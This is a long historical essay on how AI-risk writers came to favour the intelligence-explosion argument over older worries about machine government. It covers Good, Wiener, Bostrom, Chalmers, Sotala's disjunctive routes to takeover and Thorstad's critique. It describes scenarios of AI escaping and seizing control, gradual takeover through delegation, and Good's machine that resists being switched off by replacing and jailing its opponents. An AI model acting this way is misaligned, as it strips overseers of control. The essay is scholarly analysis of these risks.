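Asimov appears in this table because of his laws of robotics. "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines that obey those laws end up running the world economy, would have been a more relevant citation for anyone interested in government.

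Citations are only part of the evidence, since an author can discuss machine government without citing earlier writers on it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom listed ways humanity could lose its future and sorted them into four groups. In his definitions, a posthuman is a far more capable descendant or successor of present people, and an upload is a human mind copied into a computer.

| Group | What happens | Entries about machines or governments |
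|---|---|---|
| Bangs | A sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life from Earth | Nuclear holocaust; badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunches | People survive but can never become posthuman | A misguided world government that stops technological progress |
| Shrieks | Posthumans arise but achieve only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable | Takeover by an upload that improves itself; flawed superintelligence; a repressive global regime |
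| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value | Evolution that wears away human values |

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were, and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. His example is a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

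Bostrom's list mostly has separate entries for machines and governments. They appear together under the repressive global regime, where he suggests that a small group of people might control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. Wiener had a similar fear about who would own the machine, but Bostrom's version depends on a superintelligence that arrives suddenly. The list has no entry for a world in which people hand over decisions to merely adequate machines and cannot regain control of them. Whimpers are gradual enough to cover dependence, but Bostrom attributes them to evolution among posthumans, and the people in Forster's cells are still human.

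### Two histories from inside the field

Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, is the best evidence of what people in the field knew about their predecessors. It runs up to 1993, and he warned against crediting its ideas to "a Few Great Men". Of its thirteen dated entries, three are devoted to Good alone and none to Wiener.

Muehlhauser includes most of the stories of machine government, but files them under ideas from the later literature. He puts Williamson's "With Folded Hands" under the fragility of human values and "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for a machine achieving its goal in a way its makers never wanted. He lists Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" as further reading on the same topic. Cade and *Colossus* appear under military arms races and the tendency towards a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top.

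These headings are fair but incomplete. Williamson's robots do follow a badly worded directive, but people also let them in willingly, which Muehlhauser's summary omits. Asimov's story fits its heading less well, because Byerley and Calvin disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Reading the story only as a case of mistaken values means taking Byerley's side. These works all involve a handover of power, but it has no heading of its own.

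Wiener's absence is harder to understand. Muehlhauser left out works that dealt only with whether AI was possible or when it would arrive, but Wiener's 1960 article is about neither. Its warnings about slow operators and about a war machine trained on games would have fitted the timeline. Readers suggested additions in the comments, including a 1951 remark by Good and the film *The Terminator*, but none suggested Wiener.

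One reader doubted that the history had been worth the time. Someone who appears to be Muehlhauser replied that one motive was the remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, and added, "This did not turn out to be the case, however." That result is close to what one would expect if the history was a search for early versions of current ideas. Such a search finds ideas that later authors already had, and it has no obvious place for a concern they had dropped.

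In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden (2023) divided the history of thinking about AI risk into three periods: speculation up to about 2000, formal work up to *Superintelligence*, and a more experimental period that followed the success of deep learning. Burden did not mention Wiener in any of them. He mentioned Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Asimov's laws and Butler's letter about machines in a single sentence, as examples of an old fear that creations will turn on their makers. He then traced the subject from Turing, Good and Vinge to Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

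Burden and his co-authors describe the early ideas as purely speculative, without a formal framework or the observations needed to support such grand claims. They also report that the astronomer Martin Rees put Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". This judgement is reasonable for Vinge but less so for Wiener, who had both mathematics and a working checkers program to argue from. Wiener would have been hard to fit into a history that begins with speculation and ends with rigour.

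Near its end, the chapter presents machine government as something new. Its account of developments after 2014 includes a scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which companies and governments gradually give AI systems work such as law enforcement, manufacturing and running firms. The systems pursue slightly wrong targets, like reducing *reported* crime, and competition keeps everyone using them. The process becomes irreversible without any particular moment when it does so. The chapter illustrates how ordinary this is with the line "just imagine replacing today's powerful corporations and states with machines". Wiener had gone further in 1950, when he described corporations and armies as already being machines.

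Other old worries return in the same way. Burden and his co-authors list among the newer sources of risk nuclear instability caused by AI and a decline in people's ability to deliberate, with a reference from 2020 for each. People had feared an automated nuclear war since at least the early 1960s. The present versions may well be better arguments, since their authors know what modern AI can do, but a reader of this history would think the field discovered these dangers after it had considered superintelligence.

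### The parts of Good that people quote

Good is the only early author whom all these writers accept, and he also wrote about machine government. In 1962, three years before his famous paper, he described the intelligence explosion in plainer terms in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and for a little more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

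Good then said that the machines could make useful suggestions about politics and economics, and would have to, because they would cause problems themselves. By ending disease they would overpopulate the world, and the robots they designed would put people out of work. He thought the suggestions would be effective provided that they were sensible and came from "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He was at least partly joking, but the joke is about how machines acquire authority, a subject missing from the five steps of his 1965 argument.

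Good wanted there eventually to be only one such oracle, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought, the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to join together. He called this "a possible route to world government" and added, "Oracles of the world unite!" He also thought that machines that communicated closely enough could count as one machine or several, depending on the definition.

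In Jones's *Colossus*, four years later, an American and a Soviet machine also join together, but their governments have already given them control of the missiles, while Good's oracles only advise. Good doesn't explain how the United Nations would control the combined machine, or why two hostile governments would each let their best adviser merge with the other's.

Good saw the intelligence explosion as a way to reach machine government, an idea he rather liked. Later writers kept the explosion but have written much less about the United Nations.

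Quotations from Good's 1965 paper are selective too. Its introduction begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The same sentence opens Good's abstract in the catalogue at Virginia Tech, where he taught. The documentary filmmaker Barrat complained in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paper almost always leave out this sentence and the closing condition that the machine be docile enough to say how to control it.

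Barrat is right that later writers left out Good's first sentence. Vinge, Bostrom in *Superintelligence* and Burden in 2023 all started their quotations with the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Without the first sentence, a reader can't tell that Good was arguing for building the machine soon. Writers kept his closing condition more often than Barrat suggests. All three included it, though Muehlhauser cut it from a longer history that he published just before the timeline. After the quotation, Vinge remarked that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences".

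The timeline does include a version of the sentence, but by Julius Lukasiewicz. He wrote in 1974 that human survival might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes him to show that people cannot predict what such a machine would do.

By 1970 Good was more worried, though he still saw machines as a possible way to peace. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine and mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace", which would rest on international cooperation by computer. The paper also contains his passage on switching off the power, in which the machine chooses its own operators, replaces them with robots, and then has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.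 Good concluded that people must watch the motivation of machines "just as we should with politicians".

Muehlhauser introduces the passage as an argument that a superintelligence would outsmart anyone who tried to turn it off. The machine in the passage does need to be clever, but it also makes appointments, sets pay and puts people in prison, which it can do only because people already follow its advice.

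Hardly anyone had taken up this discussion in the meantime. Muehlhauser and Salamon's (2012) survey of the evidence for an intelligence explosion appears to have been the first work to cite Good's 1970 paper for its discussion of machine superintelligence. Good founded the standard account, and his paper still apparently went unused for forty-two years, so it isn't very surprising that AI risk writers overlooked Cade, whom few people had heard of.

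Good changed his mind about the first sentence. In a biographical note he wrote when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 1998, he said he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He thought people were lemmings. Nobody read the note out at the ceremony, and Barrat found it years later among papers that Good's assistant had given him. Barrat took it as support for his view that the intelligence explosion would end badly. But Good's reason, which Cade had also given in 1966, concerns what governments do to one another before any machine has to outwit them.

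### How much silence proves

It is fairly certain that by 2012 Muehlhauser knew about Cade, *Colossus*, Williamson and "The Evitable Conflict", and had published the references where anyone in the field could find them, and that by 2014 Bostrom knew Wiener's 1960 article. Ignorance may explain what writers left out in 2001, but it is a weaker explanation for what they left out after these dates.

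A missing name is much weaker evidence of what an author had read than a citation is. Suppose a historian thinks it 80 per cent likely that a certain author had read Wiener's warnings. Suppose also that an author who had read them would cite them in three works out of ten, and one who hadn't would never cite them. If a work by this author doesn't mention Wiener, the chance that the author had read him falls only from 80 per cent to about 74 per cent (0.56/0.76).

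The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why the two kinds of text need different treatment. Muehlhauser was collecting early warnings, so if he had known of Wiener's and thought them relevant, he would probably have included them, say nine times in ten. Starting from the same 80 per cent, the omission lowers the chance that he knew them and thought them relevant to 0.08/0.28, or about 29 per cent. So Wiener's absence from a history is better evidence than his absence from an argument about how to build a friendly machine. But it doesn't show whether the author had never seen the article or had read it and thought it concerned something else.

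Writers can also have a reason to leave out stories they know well. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom warned that people judge what is plausible by films and novels, so they overrate disasters that make a good plot. He called this "good-story bias." Anyone who took the warning seriously would avoid citing *Colossus* in a paper about extinction, even if he knew the book well. The warning applies at least as much to a sudden machine revolt as to a slow loss of control, because a slow loss of control is hard to film.

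Much of the early discussion had no bibliography. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson took part in the Extropians' mailing list, which began in 1991. According to Muehlhauser, subscribers had agreed to keep the posts from before 1998 private, and getting permission from all of them would be nearly impossible. He collected the posts he could find from 1998 onwards, and a reader noticed that the archive also went back to 1996. There is no public record of which other stories subscribers discussed in the first five years, when people who had grown up on Asimov were working out what they thought of Vinge.

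## The case that the stronger argument won

A defender of Bostrom and Yudkowsky can say that they kept the intelligence explosion because it was the better argument. It needs few premises, and if it is right, people get no second chance. By contrast, people can usually take a decision back from an ordinary machine, and many experts already worry about such machines. The governments that tried to plan with computers also achieved little. Someone who had read everything from Dubarle to *Colossus* might still have dropped machine government for these reasons.

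### A short argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers laid out the argument for an intelligence explosion so that opponents could see which claims they would have to deny. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" for intelligence beyond that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human's as that human's is beyond a mouse's.

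1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
4. Absent defeaters, then, AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

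Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise holds if people first build AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain may not be either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Programming and machine learning usually are, because engineers can improve the program or the learning algorithm.

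Chalmers thought the third premise, Good's loop, rested crucially on a "proportionality thesis" that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, they become a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations. Chalmers admitted that the gains might instead halve with each generation, in which case the machines would never get more than about 21 per cent above their starting level.

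Chalmers's paper defines its terms and doesn't count every possible obstacle as a defeater, though a listener at one of his talks complained that he would not define his terms and that "absent defeaters" excused anything that might get in the way. The complaint appeared in a post published online by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. The "absent defeaters" clause does set aside most of what people might decide to do about AI. Vinge expected that competition would keep people from stopping it, and Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that a "competition explosion" belongs in Chalmers's account for this reason. Competition also drives nations to delegate in Cade's argument, so the two ideas of machine rule share a premise about politics.

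Chalmers concluded only that AI++ will exist. He noted that people care about particular abilities, including the ability to take over the world, and that whether these grow with intelligence is a further question. An argument for machine rule needs at least two more premises, that such a machine could take power and that its goals would lead it to do so.

Machine government fits into a list just as short:

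1. Machines will become good enough to make most important decisions.
2. If they do, people will hand those decisions over, because anyone who refuses will lose to rivals who don't.
3. Once people have handed the decisions over, they will be unable to take them back.

The first of these premises is easier to accept than Chalmers's, because no machine has to match a person at everything. The third is harder, since people can need a machine without having to obey it. The argument for the explosion is not much shorter than the one for machine government.

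### No second try

The argument from the stakes is better. Chalmers wrote that even a small chance of an explosion would make it worth thinking about how to influence the outcome. The Singularity Institute's overview, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), explained that this thinking had to come first because an AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop safety measures.

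Such an AI might also make a million successive changes to its own code, and none of them could be allowed to have catastrophic effects. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 37 per cent. Engineers normally learn from failures such as collapsed bridges, but Bostrom had already written in *Existential Risks* that people cannot deal with this kind of danger by trial and error.

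A sensible person could put the intelligence explosion ahead of a slower, more likely danger if people could usually reverse the slower one. Suppose the explosion has a 5 per cent chance of permanently ending human control, and harmful dependence on machines has a 20 per cent chance of happening, but people would reverse it nine times out of ten. Dependence then has a 2 per cent chance of becoming permanent, so the explosion should come first. If people would reverse dependence only half the time, that chance rises to 10 per cent, and dependence should come first.

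The case for putting the intelligence explosion first depends on whether people can take back decisions they have delegated to machines, and in everyday cases they can. A ministry can cancel its contract for a forecasting system, and a firm can go back to its old software. Other people also worked on the risks of delegation, including arms-control specialists and engineers who studied how pilots cope with automatic controls. The Singularity Institute described itself as too small to do all the research it thought necessary, and a small institute is right to work on what others neglect.

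But control is harder to take back from machines outside everyday cases. A nation that takes its missiles back from a machine while its rival does not may be in serious trouble. A slow process can also have a last chance to turn back, which people may miss because nothing dramatic happens that day. The existing experts did not quite cover this either. An engineer who studies autopilots wants to prevent crashes, and would not normally ask whether a society that automates everything could reverse that decision.

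The failure of the planning projects is the weakest of the four reasons. The military ended Cybersyn and rival officials withheld funding from OGAS, so neither project tested how much power a working planning machine would gain. AI had a poor record too. Chalmers acknowledged that every path to it had proved surprisingly difficult and that its pioneers had repeatedly promised too much. Yudkowsky and colleagues correctly argued that past underestimates of the difficulty did not guarantee that AI would never succeed. The same is true of planning, so anyone who gave up on machine planners in 2000 because of past failures had as much reason to give up on AI.

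A defender could answer that planning by computer needed much better AI, and that once such AI existed, the main worry would be its intelligence. Yudkowsky's rule against relying on a machine's limits supports this answer. The answer holds if machines pass quickly from useful to superhuman. If they remain merely useful for thirty years, people will have that long to hand decisions over to them.

### Detailed stories

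Muehlhauser and Salamon gave another reason in their 2012 survey, and it counts directly against novels like *Colossus*. They said they would not tell detailed stories about the future, because a story can be improbable even if each step is probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent.

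People are bad at noticing that adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations were. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion made a better story, even though an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

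*Colossus* has the same appeal, because each turn of its plot makes the next feel natural. An author who wanted to be taken seriously had good reason to leave it out. The 2010 overview said the Singularity Institute was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of replies to sceptics, answered the charge of science fiction by saying the issue was "probability and prediction" rather than literary genre.

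But the intelligence explosion also depends on several steps. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen multiplied the probabilities of three: that people build human-level AI within a hundred years, that it rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, and that the world changes beyond recognition as a result. He thought a reasonable person could put the first two anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and the third from 0.2 to 0.9, which makes the probability of all three between 0.2 per cent and just over 70 per cent. More moderate limits give a range of about 1 to 50 per cent.

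A reader objected that the answer depended on how many steps Nielsen chose to count. Nielsen replied that splitting a step in two changes nothing, because the probabilities of the two parts must multiply to the original figure. He was right about the mathematics, but only careful estimators adjust their figures this way. A step of 0.8 should become two steps of about 0.89 each. Someone who gives each half 0.8 out of habit can make almost anything look unlikely by describing it in enough detail. So the 11 per cent for a ten-step story may partly reflect how finely the teller divided it.

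The more serious problem with using the rule against machine government is that a story describes only one way of reaching an outcome. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, distinguishes two kinds of model. In a conjunctive model, several things must all happen for a disaster to occur, so it is no more likely than the least likely of them. Any one of several things is enough in a disjunctive model, which makes the disaster at least as likely as the most likely of them.

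Muehlhauser and Salamon knew this. Immediately after their rule, they said they would look instead for outcomes that can come about by several paths, as eyes did in evolution, and they thought an intelligence explosion was one. Vinge had taken a similar view in 1983, when he wrote that nobody could yet predict the process leading to the singularity but that it was "not important", as Fisher and Severini report. None of the three applied the same reasoning to people losing control to machines, which can also happen by several paths, including an explosion.

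Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher then working with the Foundational Research Institute, did apply it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes the usual scenario, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He agreed with critics that it carries "lots of burdensome details", and responded with a table of alternatives for each part. For instance, the AI might escape, or its owners might release it to make money. Or its official role might be only to advise a company, but nobody there wants to risk their job by going against advice that has never been wrong.

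Some combinations in the table don't need superintelligence. Sotala points out that ordinary human intelligence is enough to start a third world war for whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal. Another combination, "the gradual takeover", is machine government. Companies, governments and individuals voluntarily turn functions over to AIs until they depend on the AIs, which come to make all the decisions.

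An earlier post, Sotala (2016), *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, lists four routes by which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over people. One is a gradual transfer of control, and none excludes the others. Suppose each route has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.8, so that an author following the rule would not bother with it. Each route then has a 0.107 chance of succeeding. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.893 to the fourth power, or about 0.635, so the chance that at least one succeeds is more than a third.

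The routes can't be independent, because they all require someone to build capable machines. If they share their first five steps, the chance of completing those is 0.328. The chance that at least one route then completes its own five steps is 0.796, so the overall chance that any route is completed is 0.26.

| Routes to machine rule, each with ten steps at 0.8 | Chance that at least one succeeds |
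|---|---|
| One route | 11% |
| Four routes that share their first five steps | 26% |
| Three independent routes | 29% |
| Four independent routes | 37% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern is general. A person who dismisses each route because its story has too many steps ends up ignoring a danger of 26 or 37 per cent. The rule is a good reason not to believe *Colossus* in particular, but it doesn't justify leaving out the whole family of stories it belongs to. Leaving out one of the four routes makes the total too low.

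### The growth premise

Philosophers have also attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes the main objection to its assumptions about growth. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level, but sees no good reason to expect their intelligence then to grow ever faster until it is many times greater than ours. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18.

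Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and he has four further reasons for doubt. The first is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but research on chips became eighteen times less productive, so they had to spend far more on it.

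Bottlenecks are another reason. However much engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work, the whole algorithm can get at most ten times faster. Hardware also has physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already about ten atoms across.

Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power had brought at best linear gains. (Thorstad invited defenders to name a measure with exponential gains, and the research group METR has since found one in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.)

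Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought a fairly small difference in design ability explained why Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers.

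The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had already answered part of this objection in 2023. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, which is itself sceptical, they argue that growth can still feed on itself if the returns to research diminish slowly enough. A simple version of the argument starts from Bostrom's own formula:

rate of growth in intelligence = design effort ÷ difficulty of the next improvement

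Let *I* be the machines' intelligence, and suppose the difficulty of finding new ideas rises with √*I*. If a fixed number of machines do the designing, their effort is proportional to *I*, and the rate of improvement is proportional to *I* ÷ √*I*, or √*I*. The percentage growth rate then halves each time intelligence quadruples, as Thorstad would expect. But suppose the machines' work also pays for more machines, so that their number rises in proportion to *I*. Their total effort is then proportional to *I*², and the rate of improvement to *I*² ÷ √*I*. The percentage growth rate now doubles each time intelligence quadruples, even though the difficulty of finding new ideas still rises with √*I*.

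So diminishing returns alone don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Thorstad claims only that they leave defenders with a good deal to prove. The reply also makes his point about bottlenecks more important, because someone has to build the factories and power stations for all those machines.

Thorstad's objection is much stronger against Bostrom's eighteen months than against Chalmers, who allowed decades. A hundredfold rise over fifty years needs growth of less than 10 per cent a year. Prinz (2013) concluded from Chalmers's timetable that AI++ would not arrive within the lifetime of anyone now alive. This is a little harsh, since Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but it points to a difficulty for defenders of the argument. The version with modest premises describes a slow explosion, which gives people time to make mistakes and correct them. Only a fast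 explosion rules out a second try, and it needs the growth that Thorstad doubts. An author who claims both that the argument assumes little and that everything depends on the first attempt is therefore using two different arguments.

If Thorstad is right, machine government is hardly less plausible, because he accepts that machines may come close to human intelligence, and such machines would be good enough to run a ministry.

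### Reasons given at the time

The "no second try" argument is the most likely to have influenced the choice. Bostrom made it in general terms in 2002, and the Singularity Institute applied it to AI in 2010. The dislike of storytelling was also on record by 2010, and Muehlhauser and Salamon explained it in 2012. Both reasons could well have persuaded people to write about the intelligence explosion first.

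The claim that the intelligence explosion needs few premises was partly added later. Good set out the steps in 1965, but Yudkowsky was treating rapid self-improvement as the background to his whole subject in 2001, nine years before Chalmers examined the premises one by one. Chalmers remarked that most earlier discussion had taken place outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books. Academic scrutiny followed in a symposium with 26 contributions, to which Chalmers replied.

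Writers in the field examined the growth premise most closely even later. In a 2013 announcement headed *New report*, Yudkowsky named the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, meaning how much better a mind gets at improving minds when it improves itself. He proposed that each side next write down its assumptions about these returns formally, so that people could test them against history. By then the explosion had been the standard account for more than a decade. The argument may still be good, since people often have a sound hunch before they can defend it. But others had made their choice years before Chalmers wrote his analysis, so it can't have been their reason.

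The other two reasons, that people could reverse delegation and that the planning projects had failed, look like reconstructions, because the 2010 overview states neither. Its remark that competition would undermine a treaty on AI even suggests that delegation would be hard to reverse, since nations afraid to hold back on AI would also struggle to take decisions away from it.

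## The case that people inherited what they had read

Perhaps the people who wrote about AI risk never rejected machine government and had simply read other things. The science behind machine government had almost disappeared from American universities by the time Yudkowsky was born, in 1979. He chose his subject at sixteen, after borrowing a book by Vinge from a library, so the careful papers of 2010 and 2012 came too late to persuade him.

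### How AI left cybernetics behind

John McCarthy, a young professor at Dartmouth College, used the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer research project. In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) wrote that he invented the term partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cyberneticians were wrong to concentrate on analog feedback, in which a continuously varying signal such as a voltage carries the correction. He also didn't want to have to accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

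McCarthy had another reason for the new name. He and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been collecting papers for a volume with a deliberately modest title, *Automata Studies*. He found many of the papers pedestrian and wanted a name that stated the goal openly. Neither reason concerned machine government. If the new name helped keep Wiener's books off AI reading lists, his political warnings disappeared along with his work on analog feedback, without anyone having to disagree with the warnings.

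The new field also had a narrower idea of what counts as thinking. *Conjoined Twins*, a history of early AI in Communications of the ACM, contrasts two views. Edmund Berkeley, who wrote the first popular book on computers in 1949, considered any machine a mechanical brain if it handled information and flexibly controlled the order of its own operations. Herbert Simon thought a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll. Simon's view prevailed, and AI researchers worked on tasks that people did well and computers did badly. Checking factory returns for a ministry is much more like processing a payroll than proving a theorem, so a student who learned AI in the 1980s had little reason to come across a machine that did it.

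Universities then separated the people who studied the brain from those who wrote programs. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) dates the split to the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, after which the two groups had little to do with each other. The break was probably less clean. Shannon worked on both sides, and the historian Ronald Kline calls the relationships between the fields in the 1950s "complex" in the abstract of *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011).

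AI fared far better than cybernetics after the two fields separated. Four of the first eleven people to win the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were AI pioneers, and they founded the three leading American centres for the subject. Heinz von Foerster's laboratory at the University of Illinois, the main American centre for cybernetics, lost its government funding in the early 1970s under the Mansfield Amendment, which cut off money for research without a military mission. Von Foerster retired in 1976. Umpleby reports that other cybernetics programmes usually closed when their founders retired or died.

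The American Society for Cybernetics held no meetings in the late 1970s, and afterwards it usually had fewer than 400 members. It existed partly because of the idea of machine government. Some people in the Soviet Union had hoped that cybernetics would supply a theory for running a planned economy, and the Soviet government funded the field generously. Officials in Washington began to worry about a "cybernetics gap", and in 1964 a luncheon club whose members included someone from the CIA founded the society.

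Accounts differ on whether AI researchers pushed cybernetics out or it died by itself. *Conjoined Twins* describes AI's leaders drawing firm boundaries to exclude topics inherited from cybernetics. Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) finds no concerted shift, according to David Auerbach's review in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*. The leading figures died, and the younger generation cared less for the subject. The two accounts are compatible, since McCarthy could keep cybernetics out of his own field but had no power to close a laboratory in Illinois. Neither McCarthy nor Umpleby was neutral. Umpleby took his doctorate at Illinois and later became president of the society.

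A subject without students also loses credit for its ideas. Umpleby gives the example of the Santa Fe Institute, whose researchers on complex systems rarely refer to earlier work in cybernetics. Similarly, *On AI vs/as cybernetics* points out that Wiener's agenda, with its statistics and pattern recognition, now dominates the field that McCarthy named artificial intelligence. AI researchers revived the methods but not the books about who would control them.

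### From Vinge to Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In a September 1998 post to the Extropians' mailing list, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky described how he had found his subject (Yudkowsky, 1998). He had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a journalist's book about people who hoped to settle space, freeze the dead and copy minds into computers. Then he borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. On page 47 he read that history would reach "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down. His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his next was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

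That December, Yudkowsky (1998) gave the list a fuller account of his reading. He had read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, on minds and formal systems, at about fourteen, between the other two books. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, had read the same books in a different order and hadn't become a "radical Singularitarian". Yudkowsky joked in reply that people had to read the three in the correct order, the first for enthusiasm, Hofstadter for an understanding of AI, and Vinge last, to "turn into a FANATIC".

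Yudkowsky's recollection is good evidence because the events were only two or three years old and he wasn't trying to win an argument about Wiener. But it covers only the books that changed his life, and he must have read many others. Sullivan's case also shows that people can read the same books and reach different conclusions.

Yudkowsky's own conclusions changed too. When he first read Vinge, he was sure that the superhuman "Powers" would be ethical, and he took this to mean that he would survive and become one of them. By September 1998 he still expected them to be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for spare atoms because it was efficient, and he still wanted to bring the singularity about. So he inherited the singularity as a goal, and only later came to argue that it would probably kill everyone. His reading explains where he started much better than it explains the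 position that made him famous.

Vinge's book also contained a story about delegation, its title novella. The villain, the Mailman, is a program that an American security agency set up to protect government data and then forgot to shut down. It thinks slowly, grows unnoticed for years, and gradually gains control of the world's computer networks, without anyone having to build a machine that designs a better one.

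Yudkowsky knew about the slow AI in the book. In the December post he teased Sullivan for probably having imagined "a slow AI seventy years away, just like in the book", because Sullivan had read Vinge before he appreciated how fast technology can move. Yudkowsky set the slow AI aside because he expected a fast one, so at least in this instance he was choosing between two ideas in the same book.

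Other readers took different ideas from *True Names*. In *Singular Visionary*, his *Wired* interview with Vinge, Kelly reported that many veterans of the internet credited the story with shaping their ideas about policy, and the questions he listed were about privacy, anonymity and multiple identities. Vinge also told him that human intervention was becoming "a weaker and weaker constraint" on technology, a remark Butler's professor could have made. Kelly moved on from it and asked about Vinge's dream in life.

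The evidence about Bostrom is thinner. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how, as a Swedish teenager in 1989, he took a library book of nineteenth-century German philosophy to a forest clearing and felt euphoric about what he might learn. He doesn't like science fiction, so he is unlikely to have come to the subject the way Yudkowsky did.

The Extropians' mailing list is a more plausible route. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that its members proposed many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public. That is a later researcher's judgement, not Bostrom's own recollection, and it doesn't show what Bostrom had read before he joined. The case for inheritance is therefore strong for Yudkowsky but mostly circumstantial for Bostrom.

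### Good among the cyberneticians

Good himself came out of cybernetics. Husbands and Holland, in *The Ratio Club*, list him among the twenty-one members of the club, a dining club that met in London from 1949 to 1955 and formed much of the core of British cybernetics. John Bates, the neurologist who founded it, wanted people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Turing belonged, and McCulloch came when he was in Britain. Wiener meant to visit, but travel difficulties and poor health seem to have prevented him.

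The lecture in which Good introduced the intelligence explosion was mostly about perceptrons, which belonged to the brain-inspired research that AI's leaders later pushed aside. The idea therefore came at least partly from cybernetics. It survived the decline of cybernetics, so that decline can't be the whole reason why writers dropped machine government.

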